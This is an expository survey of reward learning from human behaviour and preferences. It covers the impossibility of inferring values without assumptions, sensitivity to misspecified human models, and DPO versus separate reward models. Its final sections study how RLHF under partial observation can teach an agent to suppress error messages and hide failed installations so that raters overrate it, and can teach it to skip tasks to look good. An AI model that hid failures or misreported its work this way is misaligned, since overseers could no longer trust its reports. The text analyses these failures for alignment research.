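When a learner watches a person instead of receiving rewards, the distortion occurs as the person turns goals into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) represents this step by a planner, a function $p$ that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. A perfectly rational person's planner returns the best policy for any reward function, and forgetfulness or impulsiveness makes the returned policy worse.

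A planner–reward pair $(p,R)$ fits an observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the learner knows how the environment works and knows $\pi$ completely, so it can predict what the person would do in every state. Watching the person in more tasks therefore adds nothing, unlike in Amin and colleagues' setting, where the person was optimal in every task.

If any planner is possible, the feasible set contains every reward function, because one possible planner returns $\pi$ whatever reward it receives. The bound of half the maximum regret therefore applies again. A reviewer for NIPS 2018, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, thought this part added little to Everitt and colleagues' theorem and that the real novelty was in the next part.

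Endlessly many theories fit any set of measurements, and scientists choose among them by preferring simple ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this principle does not rule out contrived explanations, such as a planner that ignores its reward, because the true planner and reward are no simpler.

Take someone who plays chess and loses. Most people would say that the player wanted to win and made mistakes. Three other explanations fit the same moves:

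| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the player |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $p_\pi$: returns $\pi$ for every reward | 0 for everything | Wants nothing, and would move this way regardless |
| $p_g$: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | $R_\pi$: 1 for the action $\pi$ takes, 0 for any other | Wanted to make exactly these moves, and succeeded |
| $-p_g$: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | $-R_\pi$ | Wanted to avoid exactly these moves, and failed every time |

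Each planner-reward pair in the table produces $\pi$. The planner $p_\pi$ returns $\pi$ by definition. In any state, $\pi$ takes the action with the highest value of $R_\pi$, so $p_g(R_\pi)=\pi$. In the last row, the two minus signs cancel, so the result is again $\pi$.

An assistant that accepted one of these explanations would help the player poorly. With a reward of 0, it would have no reason to prefer one move over another. With $R_\pi$, it would copy the player's moves, including the blunders, and with $-R_\pi$, it would make any move except the player's.

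### Why simplicity does not exclude them

Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object, its Kolmogorov complexity $K$. Any pair that fits can be turned into the policy by applying the planner to the reward, which takes a short piece of extra code. So for some small constant $c_1$,

$$K(\pi)\le K(p,R)+c_1.$$

Given a program for the policy, a few more lines produce any of the three degenerate pairs. For the first of them, for example,

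$$K(p_\pi,0)\le K(\pi)+c_2\le K(p,R)+c_1+c_2.$$

This holds for every pair $(p,R)$ that fits, including the simplest, so the degenerate pairs are at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits.

A reward with the opposite sign can also fit the same behavior. For any planner $p$, define $-p$ as the planner that reverses the sign of its reward and then does what $p$ would do. If $(p,R)$ fits, then so does $(-p,-R)$, because the two reversals cancel. In the chess example, the reversed pair describes a player who wants to lose but chooses the moves an ordinary player would choose to win. The programs for the two pairs differ by only a couple of minus signs, so they are almost the same length. An assistant that inferred the reversed pair would try to make the player lose.

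Opposite rewards can also fit the same action without such a perverse planner. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house that only one possible hand can beat. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and believe, based on his confidence, that he will. The two rewards are exact opposites in this situation, but calling is sensible under both.

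If Alice were a computer program, we could inspect her code to see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, but only if we knew what the program's variables stood for. It is much harder to know what the corresponding parts of a human brain stand for. We could also watch Alice on other evenings, for instance when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would work in practice, but add that our interpretation of what we saw would rely on many assumptions about people.

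### Is the sensible explanation the simplest one?

The argument about degenerate pairs has a gap. It shows only that they are almost as simple as the simplest explanation, and small differences in complexity matter a great deal. The usual prior based on Occam's razor gives each explanation a weight of $2^{-K}$, so an extra 20 bits of program reduce the weight by a factor of about a million. If the sensible explanation were the simplest and the degenerate pairs were 20 bits longer, a learner using this prior would confidently choose the sensible one.

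Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need the sensible pair to be considerably more complex than the simplest pair. They conjecture that it is, and give several arguments. A sensible account of a person has to state how large each bias is in each situation. In anchoring experiments, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. The account also has to classify some behaviour as mistaken, and people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Studies have found systematic differences between how Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour, and some people change their minds about which choice is rational after hearing an argument. Finally, philosophers and economists have looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour for a very long time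 without finding one.

These arguments show that the sensible pair is complicated, but not that it is more complicated than the degenerate pairs. Human behaviour is also complicated, and the shortest program that reproduces it might work by representing the person's goals and how they pursue them. The degenerate pairs would then need that same program plus a few extra lines, which would make them longer than the sensible pair. Nobody has shown whether the shortest program works this way. One NIPS reviewer wanted more rigorous support for this part of the argument, but expected the central claim to hold and raised the paper's score after the authors replied.

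The argument from the sign-reversed pair doesn't depend on the conjecture. However complex the sensible pair is, the sign-reversed pair is about as complex, so simplicity gives no substantial reason to prefer either.

### The choice of language

The length of a program depends on the programming language. A language could be designed so that a single symbol stands for the sensible pair and every other pair needs an enormous program, and Occam's razor would then give the right answer. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that the steps in their constructions, such as reversing a sign or picking the action with the highest reward, have short programs. How short these programs must be is a matter of judgement, and defining a reasonable language is an open problem in the theory of complexity.

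In most uses of Occam's razor, this dependence matters less as data accumulate. Switching languages changes the complexity of any object by at most a fixed amount, and enough data contradicting the wrong theories will outweigh that change. Here the competing pairs all predict the same behaviour, so no amount of data can outweigh the effect of the language on which pair is preferred. Someone who picks a language because it favours the sensible pair is assuming the answer.

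Other definitions of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as program length does not penalise $p_\pi$, which does not use its reward and so runs as fast as the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of the reward alone favours a reward of 0, and limiting that of the planner alone favours $p_g$. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but not a combination that uses one pair in half of the states and another in the rest, which can divide the complexity between planner and reward in whatever proportion the rule requires.

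### What has to come from outside the data

Could machine learning find the biases and the reward at the same time? Rohin Shah, in a note introducing an informal version of the argument by Armstrong, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, sums up its answer as "Not without more assumptions." In terms of probability, the chance of observing policy $\pi$ if the reward is $R$ is

$$P(\pi\mid R)=\sum_p P(\pi\mid R,p)\,P(p),$$

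and it has no value until someone supplies $P(p)$, a view of how people are likely to go about getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such views normative assumptions, and compare the problem to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

The theorem does not contradict everyday experience or the performance of existing algorithms. *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*, an essay on the result, acknowledges that it looks "highly theoretical", since most people find it obvious what other people want. But Armstrong and Mindermann infer from people's agreement about what someone wants that those people share assumptions they did not get from observation alone. Another NIPS reviewer wrote that existing methods of inverse reinforcement learning perform well enough and come with some guarantees, though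 they don't guarantee the true reward. Those methods assume that people are optimal or nearly so.

Assuming only that people are better than chance at getting what they want rules out several planners. More precisely, the assumption is that a person's planner does better than random action when we average over many possible rewards, with each reward as likely as its opposite. The planner $p_\pi$ fails this test because a fixed policy does no better than chance on average. The planner $-p_g$ fails because it seeks low rewards. If $p$ does better than chance, the sign-reversed planner $-p$ also fails, because it does worse than chance by the same amount.

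But a general assumption of competence can't exclude $p_g$ paired with the explanation that the chess player wanted to make every move they made, because under that pair the player succeeds perfectly. To exclude it, we have to say that some of the moves were mistakes, and to get a useful reward we have to say which ones.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, identified this difficulty in an early essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He supposes that we have unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and that we must find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He calls this the easy version of the problem because it removes the need to collect data or compute efficiently, but he considers it wide open.

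Machine learning normally improves a model by making its predictions more accurate, but Christiano argues that a perfectly accurate model of a person also reproduces the person's mistakes. That is fine if the aim is to match an expert. To do better than the expert, the learner has to know which parts of the behaviour to keep, and a model can predict all of the behaviour accurately without identifying those parts. Christiano therefore regards the model of human error as "the main affair" of inverse reinforcement learning.

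When Christiano wrote, the error models in use were simple, such as random choice with a tendency towards better actions. He doubts that a realistic one would be any easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour. He is also unsure that there is a definite answer to what the human brain is optimising. In his view, people are not rational agents with some noise added. The most likely principled answer would be something like reproductive success, which is not what people want an assistant to pursue for them.

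He makes an exception for narrow tasks. When people drive from one place to another, they behave almost rationally, and a simple error model is close enough to the truth for the inferred goal to be useful. He does not expect this to work for designing a city or running a company.

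## How far a wrong model of the person distorts the inferred reward

Christiano's exception for driving assumes that a nearly correct model of the person leads to a nearly correct reward. Nobody has a perfect model of human behaviour, so the value of reward learning depends on whether this assumption is true. Some algorithms estimate a person's bias along with the reward, but most fit the reward as if a feedback model chosen in advance were right.

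### The closest fit

The usual method is maximum likelihood, which picks the reward parameters $\theta$ that make the observed choices as probable as possible. Let $\pi_H(a\mid s)$ be the probability that the person takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $\pi_M(a\mid s;\theta)$ the probability under the learner's model. With unlimited data, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_s\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_H(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_M(\cdot\mid s;\theta)\big)\Big].$$

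If the model of the person is right, the divergence between its predictions and the person's behaviour is zero at the true parameters $\theta^*$. A learner with a wrong model still returns the parameters that minimise this divergence, but they can be far from $\theta^*$.

Suppose a poor, a good and an excellent answer have true rewards of 0, 5 and 6. The raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, except that one time in ten they press a button at random, and the learner doesn't allow for this. They choose the good answer over the poor one 94.4% of the time instead of 99.3%, so the learner infers a gap of 2.8 instead of 5. The other two pairs give gaps of 0.9 (excellent over good) and 2.9 (excellent over poor). Since 2.8 and 0.9 don't add up to 2.9, no rewards fit all three pairs, and the compromise depends on which pairs the raters see:

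| Pairs compared | Poor | Good | Excellent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True rewards | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Poor–good and good–excellent | 0 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| Poor–excellent and good–excellent | 0 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| All three equally often | 0 | 2.5 | 3.3 |

The ranking is correct in every row, but the inferred gap between the poor and good answers is only about half its true size.

### How an almost correct model can fail

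In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask whether a small error in the model of the person guarantees a small error in the inferred reward. They measure the model's error by the KL divergence between the person's real policy and the assumed one, and the reward's error by the squared distance between the inferred and true reward parameters, $\lVert\hat\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2$.

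Their first theorem is negative. Take any problem with continuous actions, such as steering angles, along with any assumed model, any dataset and any $\varepsilon>0$. Then there is a possible person whose policy stays within $\varepsilon$ of the model in every state and for every reward, but for whom the squared error exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two reward parameters. Every action in the dataset is also the one this person is most likely to take, so bad luck in sampling doesn't explain the error. (The constant is slightly too strong. If $\hat\theta$ lies in the middle of an interval, the farthest parameter is only a quarter of the largest squared distance away.)

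The proof constructs the person after the dataset is known. It first fits the wrong model to the data to get $\hat\theta$, then picks a $\theta^*$ far from $\hat\theta$. For every reward except $\theta^*$, the person acts exactly as the model predicts. Under $\theta^*$, the person also follows the model, except within a tiny window around each action in the dataset, where the probability density jumps to a high value. This makes the observed actions the person's most likely ones. But the windows can be made so narrow that they contain almost no probability, which keeps the divergence from the model below $\varepsilon$.

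In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person makes a single decision, picking a number between 0 and 1. The reward favours high numbers if $\theta$ is near 1 and low numbers if $\theta$ is near 0. The learner sees the person pick 1 and infers that $\theta$ is about 1. But this person's $\theta$ is near 0, and they have an odd bias that multiplies the probability density of their choice by a billion in a tiny window around 1.

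Such a person would very rarely produce the dataset, because the total probability of the windows is so small. A new sample would usually move the estimate back towards $\theta^*$. Hong and colleagues consider the construction adversarial and unlikely to arise in practice.

### When a small model error keeps the reward error small

The positive theorem of Hong and colleagues assumes that both the person's policy and the learner's model are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. This means that if we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against $\theta$, the curve bends downwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least some $c>0$. In particular, once an action has started to become less likely as $\theta$ increases, it can't become more likely again. Under this assumption,

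$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\hat\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\big]\le\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_H(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\pi_M(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big].$$

The expectation on the left is over datasets, and the one on the right is over the states the person visits.

With unlimited data, the learner minimises the divergence between the person's behaviour and the model's predictions. Log-concavity makes this divergence bowl-shaped in $\theta$, and it rises by at least $\tfrac{c}{2}\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2$ above its minimum at $\hat\theta$. At $\theta^*$ it equals the divergence on the right-hand side of the theorem, so $\theta^*$ can't be far from $\hat\theta$. This argument needs only the learner's model to be log-concave.

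The guarantee depends heavily on $c$. In the button-pressing example, suppose the learner knows that the gap between the two answers lies between −5 and 5. The Bradley–Terry curve is almost flat at the ends of this range, so $c$ is 0.0066. At the true gap of 5, the divergence is only 0.071, but the theorem allows a squared error of up to 21, and the actual squared error is 4.7. For a true gap of 1 and a range from −1 to 1, $c$ is 0.20, and the theorem allows a squared error of up to 0.0136, compared with an actual 0.0131. When the gap is large, its size has little effect on people's choices, so a small error in the model can change the estimate a lot.

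Log-concavity can fail even in a simple task. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which moving up from the centre is optimal if $\theta$ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6, so as $\theta$ rises, a near-optimal person moves up less often and then more often again. Strong log-concavity also fails if two reward parameters predict the same behaviour, because the likelihood is flat between them. Hong and colleagues exclude this case by assuming the true parameters are identifiable.

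They also bound the divergence for two common biases. If the person plans with discount factor $\gamma_H$ and the learner assumes $\gamma_M$, the divergence is at most

$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma_M)(1-\gamma_H)}\;|\gamma_M-\gamma_H|,$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest possible reward. For wrong beliefs about what actions lead to, the bound is similarly proportional to the largest error in the believed transition probabilities. Both bounds are very loose. With five actions, rewards up to 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the formula gives 500, far more than any plausible divergence. So whether small biases do little harm in practice is a question for experiments.

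### Simulated and human demonstrators

Hong and colleagues first tested three grid worlds of 8 by 4 squares. Reaching the goal was worth 3, but the learner was told only that this reward was between 1 and 4. A closer waypoint gave 1 for each remaining step, lava squares gave nothing, and 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated how often moves went astray and headed for the goal even when the waypoint was much closer and safe to reach. Others were short-sighted, with a discount factor below the true value of 0.98, and settled for the waypoint. The learner's model treated all the demonstrators as noisily optimal. Under both biases, the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the divergence between the demonstrator and the model.

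The next task was Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position from 10,000 observed actions. Hong and colleagues repeated each test with ten samples. Some demonstrators misjudged how strongly the engines accelerate the craft, while others were still learning the game. Again, small divergences led to small reward errors.

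Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing a version of the game with simpler controls and trained a program to imitate their pooled play. The players tended to neglect gravity and crashed before they reached pads far from the centre. The learner initially modelled the person as a near-optimal player, and the researchers gradually mixed the imitation program's policy into that model. The reward estimate improved as the model came closer to human play.

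These results are encouraging but narrow. In each task, the learner had to infer one number within a known range, which limits how large the error could be. In the human experiment, the final model was exactly the policy that generated the data, so the estimate was bound to become accurate in the end. The experiment does show that the estimate improved along the way, with no sudden failures.

### Which biases a model can tolerate

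In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) are much more pessimistic, concluding that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. They object to measuring reward error by squared distance because it can be large between rewards that rank all policies the same way, such as $R$ and $100R$, and small between rewards that rank them in opposite ways, such as $0.01R$ and $-0.01R$.

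The STARC distance ignores differences between two rewards that can't affect how they rank policies. It replaces each reward with the smallest one that differs from it only by potential-based shaping and by how an action's expected reward divides among its outcomes. It then rescales both results to length 1 and takes half the distance between them. The result is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in exactly opposite order. A small distance also guarantees a small worst-case regret, relative to the range of returns that policies can achieve.

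Skalse and Abate call a model $\varepsilon$-robust to a kind of person if, whatever that person's true reward, every reward the learner could infer from the behaviour is within $\varepsilon$ of it. The definition also includes some technical conditions, for instance that the person never behaves in a way that is impossible under the model. They prove that the Boltzmann-rational model is $\varepsilon$-robust to a kind of person exactly when such a person always acts as a Boltzmann-rational person would with some reward within $\varepsilon$ of the true one. The model is therefore robust to a bias only if the bias affects behaviour in the same way as a small change in the reward would.

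For small $\varepsilon$, a model that assumes the person acts optimally isn't robust to any bias, except in the trivial case of one state and two actions. Even when the person does act optimally, their behaviour doesn't reveal how they rank the suboptimal policies.

Skalse and Abate prove that, for any $\varepsilon$ below 1, no continuous model, including the Boltzmann-rational one, can guarantee an inferred reward within $\varepsilon$ of the true one, even if the person's behaviour is always close to the model's predictions. Someone with a tiny reward and someone with the opposite reward both choose almost at random, so a slight change in behaviour can make one look like the other. Excluding tiny rewards doesn't help, because changes that don't affect behaviour, such as shaping, can make a reward large.

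This result is less serious than it sounds. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if someone picks A over B 50.1% of the time, the reward for A is 0.004 higher than the reward for B. Inferring the opposite preference gives the largest possible STARC distance, because STARC distance ignores scale, but choosing B instead of A loses only 0.004 in reward.

### Wrong discounting, wrong beliefs and a wrong temperature

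Skalse and Abate also prove that if the learner assumes a discount factor that is even slightly wrong, there is no guaranteed upper bound below 0.5 on the STARC distance. This holds for the optimal and Boltzmann-rational models in every environment where actions make a difference.

Suppose someone can take 1 now, or pay 196 now and receive 200 at the next step. With the correct discount factor of 0.99, the investment is worth $-196+0.99\times200=2$, so it is the better choice. But the person is slightly short-sighted and plans with 0.98, which makes it worth 0, so they tend to take the 1. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.99 infers that the investment is worth less than the alternative.

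Knowing that the person used a discount factor of 0.98 would not be enough to correct this, because the person would behave the same way if the investment cost nothing and paid nothing, and then taking the 1 really would be best. The example also depends on large payments. If no payment exceeded 3, changing the discount factor by 0.01 would change the value of the investment by at most 0.03.

Wrong beliefs about the consequences of actions cause the same problem. Skalse and Abate describe a grid where the person thinks the floor is slippery, so that a step to the right goes straight, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. In fact every step goes straight. One reward function could give 1 for any rightward move, and another could give −1 for a straight move to the right and 2 for a diagonal one. With the signs reversed for leftward moves, the person expects 1 from stepping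 right and −1 from stepping left under either function, and so behaves in the same way. On the real floor, the first function favours going right and the second favours going left. The muddy-shortcut example had the same ambiguity, but there the environment changed, whereas here the person is wrong about it. (Raters who see only part of what happened raise a separate problem.)

A wrong Boltzmann temperature, by contrast, does no harm by this measure. If the true rationality coefficient $\beta$ is 2 and the learner assumes 1, it infers twice the true reward, which ranks every policy correctly. This holds only if $\beta$ is the same for all choices. In Xing's example, where raters paid more attention to some pairs than to others, the inferred ranking was wrong. Even with a constant $\beta$, the scale of the reward matters when the learner trades it off against a KL penalty.

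### Why the two papers differ

The theorems don't contradict each other, because the two papers define error differently and allow different sets of rewards.

| | Hong and colleagues | Skalse and Abate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance between rewards | Squared distance between parameters | Difference in how they rank policies |
| Different rewards that predict the same behaviour | Excluded | Allowed |
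| Inferring twice the true reward | An error | No error |
| Mistaking a slight preference for its opposite | A small error | The largest possible error |
| What the guarantee covers | The average over datasets | Every possible true reward |

The second row matters most because the results about discounting and beliefs rely on rewards that we can't tell apart by observing the person's behaviour, and the positive theorem of Hong and colleagues excludes such pairs. Skalse and Abate criticise this exclusion because real demonstrations rarely determine a unique reward. They also call the theorem's assumption of strong log-concavity a "rather opaque condition". Hong and colleagues acknowledge that both assumptions are limitations.

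The negative results are also limited, because a single pair of rewards is enough to rule out robustness, even if the learner would do well for almost every other reward. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of possible rewards might avoid some of the problems, provided the true reward stays in the set. Hong and colleagues did this in their experiments by leaving only one number unknown.

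For a task like Lunar Lander, where we know almost everything about the reward, improving the model of the person is therefore likely to improve the estimate. When the reward function is a large neural network, many different rewards can fit the same behaviour, so we have much less reason to expect that improvement. Neither paper establishes how often large errors occur in such cases.

### Direct preference optimisation or a separate reward model?

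Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model, which might seem to worsen the distortion when raters don't follow the Bradley–Terry model.

DPO minimises the same Bradley–Terry loss as reward-model training, but with the reward written as $\tau\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. If the reward model and the policy can both represent any function and training is exact, the two methods find the same reward differences and therefore the same policy, however the raters choose. With the button-pressing raters, both methods infer a reward gap of 2.8 between the good and poor answers. If the reference policy gives the two answers equal probability and $\tau=1$, both methods produce a policy that chooses the good answer 94.4% of the time, while the best policy would choose it 99.3% of the time.

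Any difference must therefore come from limited networks, limited data or imperfect training. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) study the effects of limited networks and limited data, assuming that raters follow Bradley–Terry. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy network can't represent the best policy, the two-stage method does at least as well as DPO, and sometimes strictly better. If only the reward model is too weak, DPO does better. If both are too weak, either method can do better.

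Shi and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using another model's scores as the true reward. They compared the two-stage method with an online version of DPO, which collects new comparisons as the policy changes. The two-stage method did better when they froze half of the policy's layers, and DPO did better when they trained only the last layers of the reward model.

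They also show that a separate reward model can need less data than DPO. If only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward, the reward model's error with $n$ comparisons can shrink like $k\log d/n$, while DPO's shrinks like $d/n$ in their example. For 10 relevant features out of 1,000, these rates are roughly $69/n$ and $1000/n$, ignoring constants. DPO lacks this advantage because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so its policy has to represent how each token affects the expected reward of the finished answer. That effect can depend on many features even when the reward depends on few.

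Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, also study a policy network that can't express the true reward, so the misspecification in their title concerns the network, not the raters. They show that with such a network, DPO can reverse preferences, lower the policy's reward and depend heavily on which comparisons are in the data. Their remedy, AuxDPO, adds variables to the loss to bring the result closer to that of the two-stage method, and it outperformed DPO in their tests.

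Guo (2026) makes the most direct claim about raters in a doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon*, which argues that if choice probabilities differ from Bradley–Terry by up to $\delta$, DPO loses reward in proportion to $\delta$, while a two-stage method with a large enough reward model loses only in proportion to $\delta^2$. Guo ran simulations with 500 items and 50 trials per setting. With the largest networks, the two methods scored about the same at $\delta=0$ (0.944 for DPO and 0.942 for the two-stage method), but at $\delta=0.1$ DPO scored 0.824 and the two-stage method 0.886. With the smallest networks, the scores were closer, at 0.817 for DPO and 0.831 for the two-stage method.

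The theoretical argument has a serious gap. Guo assumes the reward network can represent a function very close to the true reward, but training won't necessarily find that function. The thesis derives DPO's error from raters who answer at random a fraction $\delta$ of the time, like the button-pressers above. A separate reward model trained on the same comparisons with the same loss has the same error, and a larger network only fits the distorted probabilities more closely. The simulations show a difference between the two methods, but this argument doesn't explain it. A proper test of the claim would vary how raters choose while giving both methods the same data and networks that can represent the same set of rewards.

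## When raters see only part of what happened

Raters who see only part of what happened can reward the wrong behaviour even when they want the right things. Someone who asks a software agent to install a program usually sees a short log and has to guess whether the installation worked. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model raters in this position and show that standard RLHF can teach an agent to hide its failures.

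### The belief matrix

Let $s$ be the full sequence of states in an episode, $G(s)$ its true return, and $o=O(s)$ what the rater sees of it. Different sequences can look the same, so the rater forms a belief $B(s\mid o)$, the probability they give to each sequence after seeing $o$. They then value the observation at its expected return under that belief:

$$(BG)(o)=\sum_s B(s\mid o)\,G(s).$$

The beliefs form a matrix $B$ with a row for each observation and a column for each sequence. When the rater compares two observations, the Bradley–Terry model applies to the values $(BG)(o)$ instead of the true returns. Lang and colleagues call this an optimistic assumption, since real raters make other mistakes.

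Suppose an installation can succeed, with a return of 5, fail visibly, with a return of 0, or fail while the agent suppresses the error message, with a return of −1. Success and hidden failure both leave a clean log. A rater who sees a clean log thinks success is 90% likely. With the columns in the order success, hidden failure, visible failure, and the rows in the order clean log, error message,

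$$B=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad G=\begin{pmatrix}5\\-1\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad BG=\begin{pmatrix}4.4\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The rater prefers the clean log to the error message 99% of the time. A standard learner assumes that raters see everything, so it gives every sequence that ends in a clean log a return of 4.4, including the hidden failure. Concealing a failure then looks 4.4 better than admitting it, when it is actually 1 worse. Concealing a failure looks better than admitting it whenever the rater thinks the chance that a clean log means success is more than one in six.

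The rater's belief may be accurate when training starts. If half of all installations fail and the untrained agent hides one failure in nine, then 90% of clean logs come from successes, as the rater believes. The table compares this agent with two others, using the same rater.

| Agent | Clean logs that are successes | Average return as the rater sees it | True average return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
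| Hides one failure in nine | 90% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Hides every failure | 50% | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| Reports every failure | 100% | 2.2 | 2.5 |

The rater's estimate is correct for the untrained agent. Training then moves the agent to the second row, where the apparent return nearly doubles while the true return falls. The honest agent is the best of the three but looks the worst. Even if the rater noticed the change and lowered their belief to 50%, a clean log would still be worth 2 to them, and hiding a failure would still score higher than reporting it. Lang and colleagues note that the problem would disappear if the rater knew exactly which policy had produced each log and reasoned perfectly about it, but they consider this unrealistic.

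### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues distinguish two ways a policy can go wrong under partial observation. Both are defined relative to a reference policy, here the one with the highest true return. A policy shows deceptive inflation if, on average, the rater overestimates its return by more than the reference's and it also looks better to the rater. It shows overjustification if, on average, the rater underestimates its return by less than the reference's but its true return is lower.

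The agent that hides every failure meets the definition of deceptive inflation, which doesn't require intent. The rater overestimates each hidden failure by 5.4, which averages 2.7 over all installations, and never overestimates the agent that reports every failure.

Overjustification means giving up too much to look good. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who has an hour a week with an advisor and spends all of it on a detailed account of last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. In their software example, an agent can install a package quietly, which logs only errors, or with verbose output that the user would prefer not to read. It can also skip the installation, which leaves the same empty log as a successful quiet installation.

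Suppose the installation nearly always works and is worth 5 with a silent log or 4 with verbose output, while skipping it is worth 0. A suspicious rater who thinks a silent log means success half the time values it at 2.5, so the agent learns to produce verbose output. A rater who is 90% sure of success values the silent log at 4.5, but the agent can get the same rating by skipping the package, without risking an error message. No level of trust makes the silent installation the best choice for this learner. In Lang and colleagues' simulations of the example, the agent also chose verbose output when the rater was suspicious and skipped the package when the rater was trusting.

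They prove that, when observations depend deterministically on states, a policy that looks best to the rater and better than the truly best policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. A policy's apparent return equals its true return plus the rater's average overestimate minus the average underestimate. A policy that is worse than the best one but looks better must therefore have a larger overestimate (deceptive inflation), a smaller underestimate (overjustification) or both. The result also covers direct preference optimisation.

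### When the learner knows what raters believe

If $B$ were known, a learning algorithm could account for the rater's limited view. Unlimited comparisons would determine $BG$ up to an added constant, but many return functions can give the same $BG$. Adding any function $G'$ with $BG'=0$ to $G$ leaves the rater's choices unchanged.

In the installation example, these are the multiples of $(1,-9,0)$, because $0.9\times1-0.1\times9=0$. Returns of 6 for success and −10 for a hidden failure therefore give a clean log the same value, 4.4, as the true returns of 5 and −1. Returns of 4 for success and 8 for a hidden failure also give 4.4, so a learner that knew the rater's beliefs exactly could still conclude that a hidden failure is the best outcome.

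The feasible set can be smaller when the return is a sum of rewards for individual states, since not every function $G'$ with $BG'=0$ is such a sum. Lang and colleagues prove that the feedback fits exactly those return functions

$$\tilde G=G+G'+c,\qquad G'\in\ker B\cap\operatorname{im}\Gamma,$$

where $c$ is a constant, $\ker B$ contains the functions that $B$ maps to zero, and $\operatorname{im}\Gamma$ contains the return functions that some reward function on states could produce. They call this intersection the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, the comparisons determine the return up to a constant, and so determine the best policy.

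For instance, suppose some failed installations later cause a crash that the user can see, and a crash never follows a success. A rater who sees a clean log and then a crash knows that the agent hid a failure. When the rater compares this with an error message followed by a crash, the crash contributes the same amount to both returns, so the comparison reveals that hiding a failure lowers the return by 1. The value of 4.4 for an ordinary clean log then implies that success is worth 5.

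Lang and colleagues tested the idea in four small simulated cases, giving the learner the rater's exact beliefs. The standard learner chose a suboptimal action every time, while the learner that accounted for these beliefs chose the best action in three cases. Two of these were versions of the verbose-output example, where the ambiguity contains only zero. In the third, the ambiguity remained, and the researchers attributed the success to luck.

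In one example, an agent can suppress error messages while it installs graphics software. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the feedback determines only the average value of these two kinds of success. A reward function can therefore fit the feedback while putting an arbitrarily high value on success with errors suppressed, as long as it lowers the value of ordinary success to match. With such a reward function, the learner still chose to suppress errors even though it knew exactly what the rater believed. Lang and colleagues also construct a case where some return functions that fit the feedback lead to a worse policy than ignoring the rater's partial view and maximising the apparent return.

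Nobody knows a real person's beliefs exactly. If the ambiguity contains only zero, a sufficiently small error in the assumed matrix causes a proportionally small error in the inferred return, although the factor can be large when $B$ makes very different returns look almost the same. People also don't form beliefs about every detail of a complex system, which is a larger obstacle. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling people's expectations about the few features that matter for the reward, or letting raters question the system about what it did.

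### False beliefs about how a robot works

Raters who see everything a robot does can still misjudge it if they are wrong about the effects of its actions. *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020) gives the example of a robot vacuum that gets stuck on hardwood floors. An owner who doesn't know this may give it a low rating for avoiding the living room. A learner that assumes the owner understands the robot would then underestimate how much the owner cares about cleaning the other rooms.

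Their method, GeReL, infers the owner's reward and beliefs together. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, had inferred beliefs about dynamics from behaviour, but took the reward as known. GeReL assumes that the rater works out what the robot should do, given their own reward and beliefs, and rates the robot by how closely it follows that plan. If $\tilde\pi(a_i\mid s_i)$ is the probability that the rater's plan gives to the robot's action at step $i$, the expected rating after $n$ steps is

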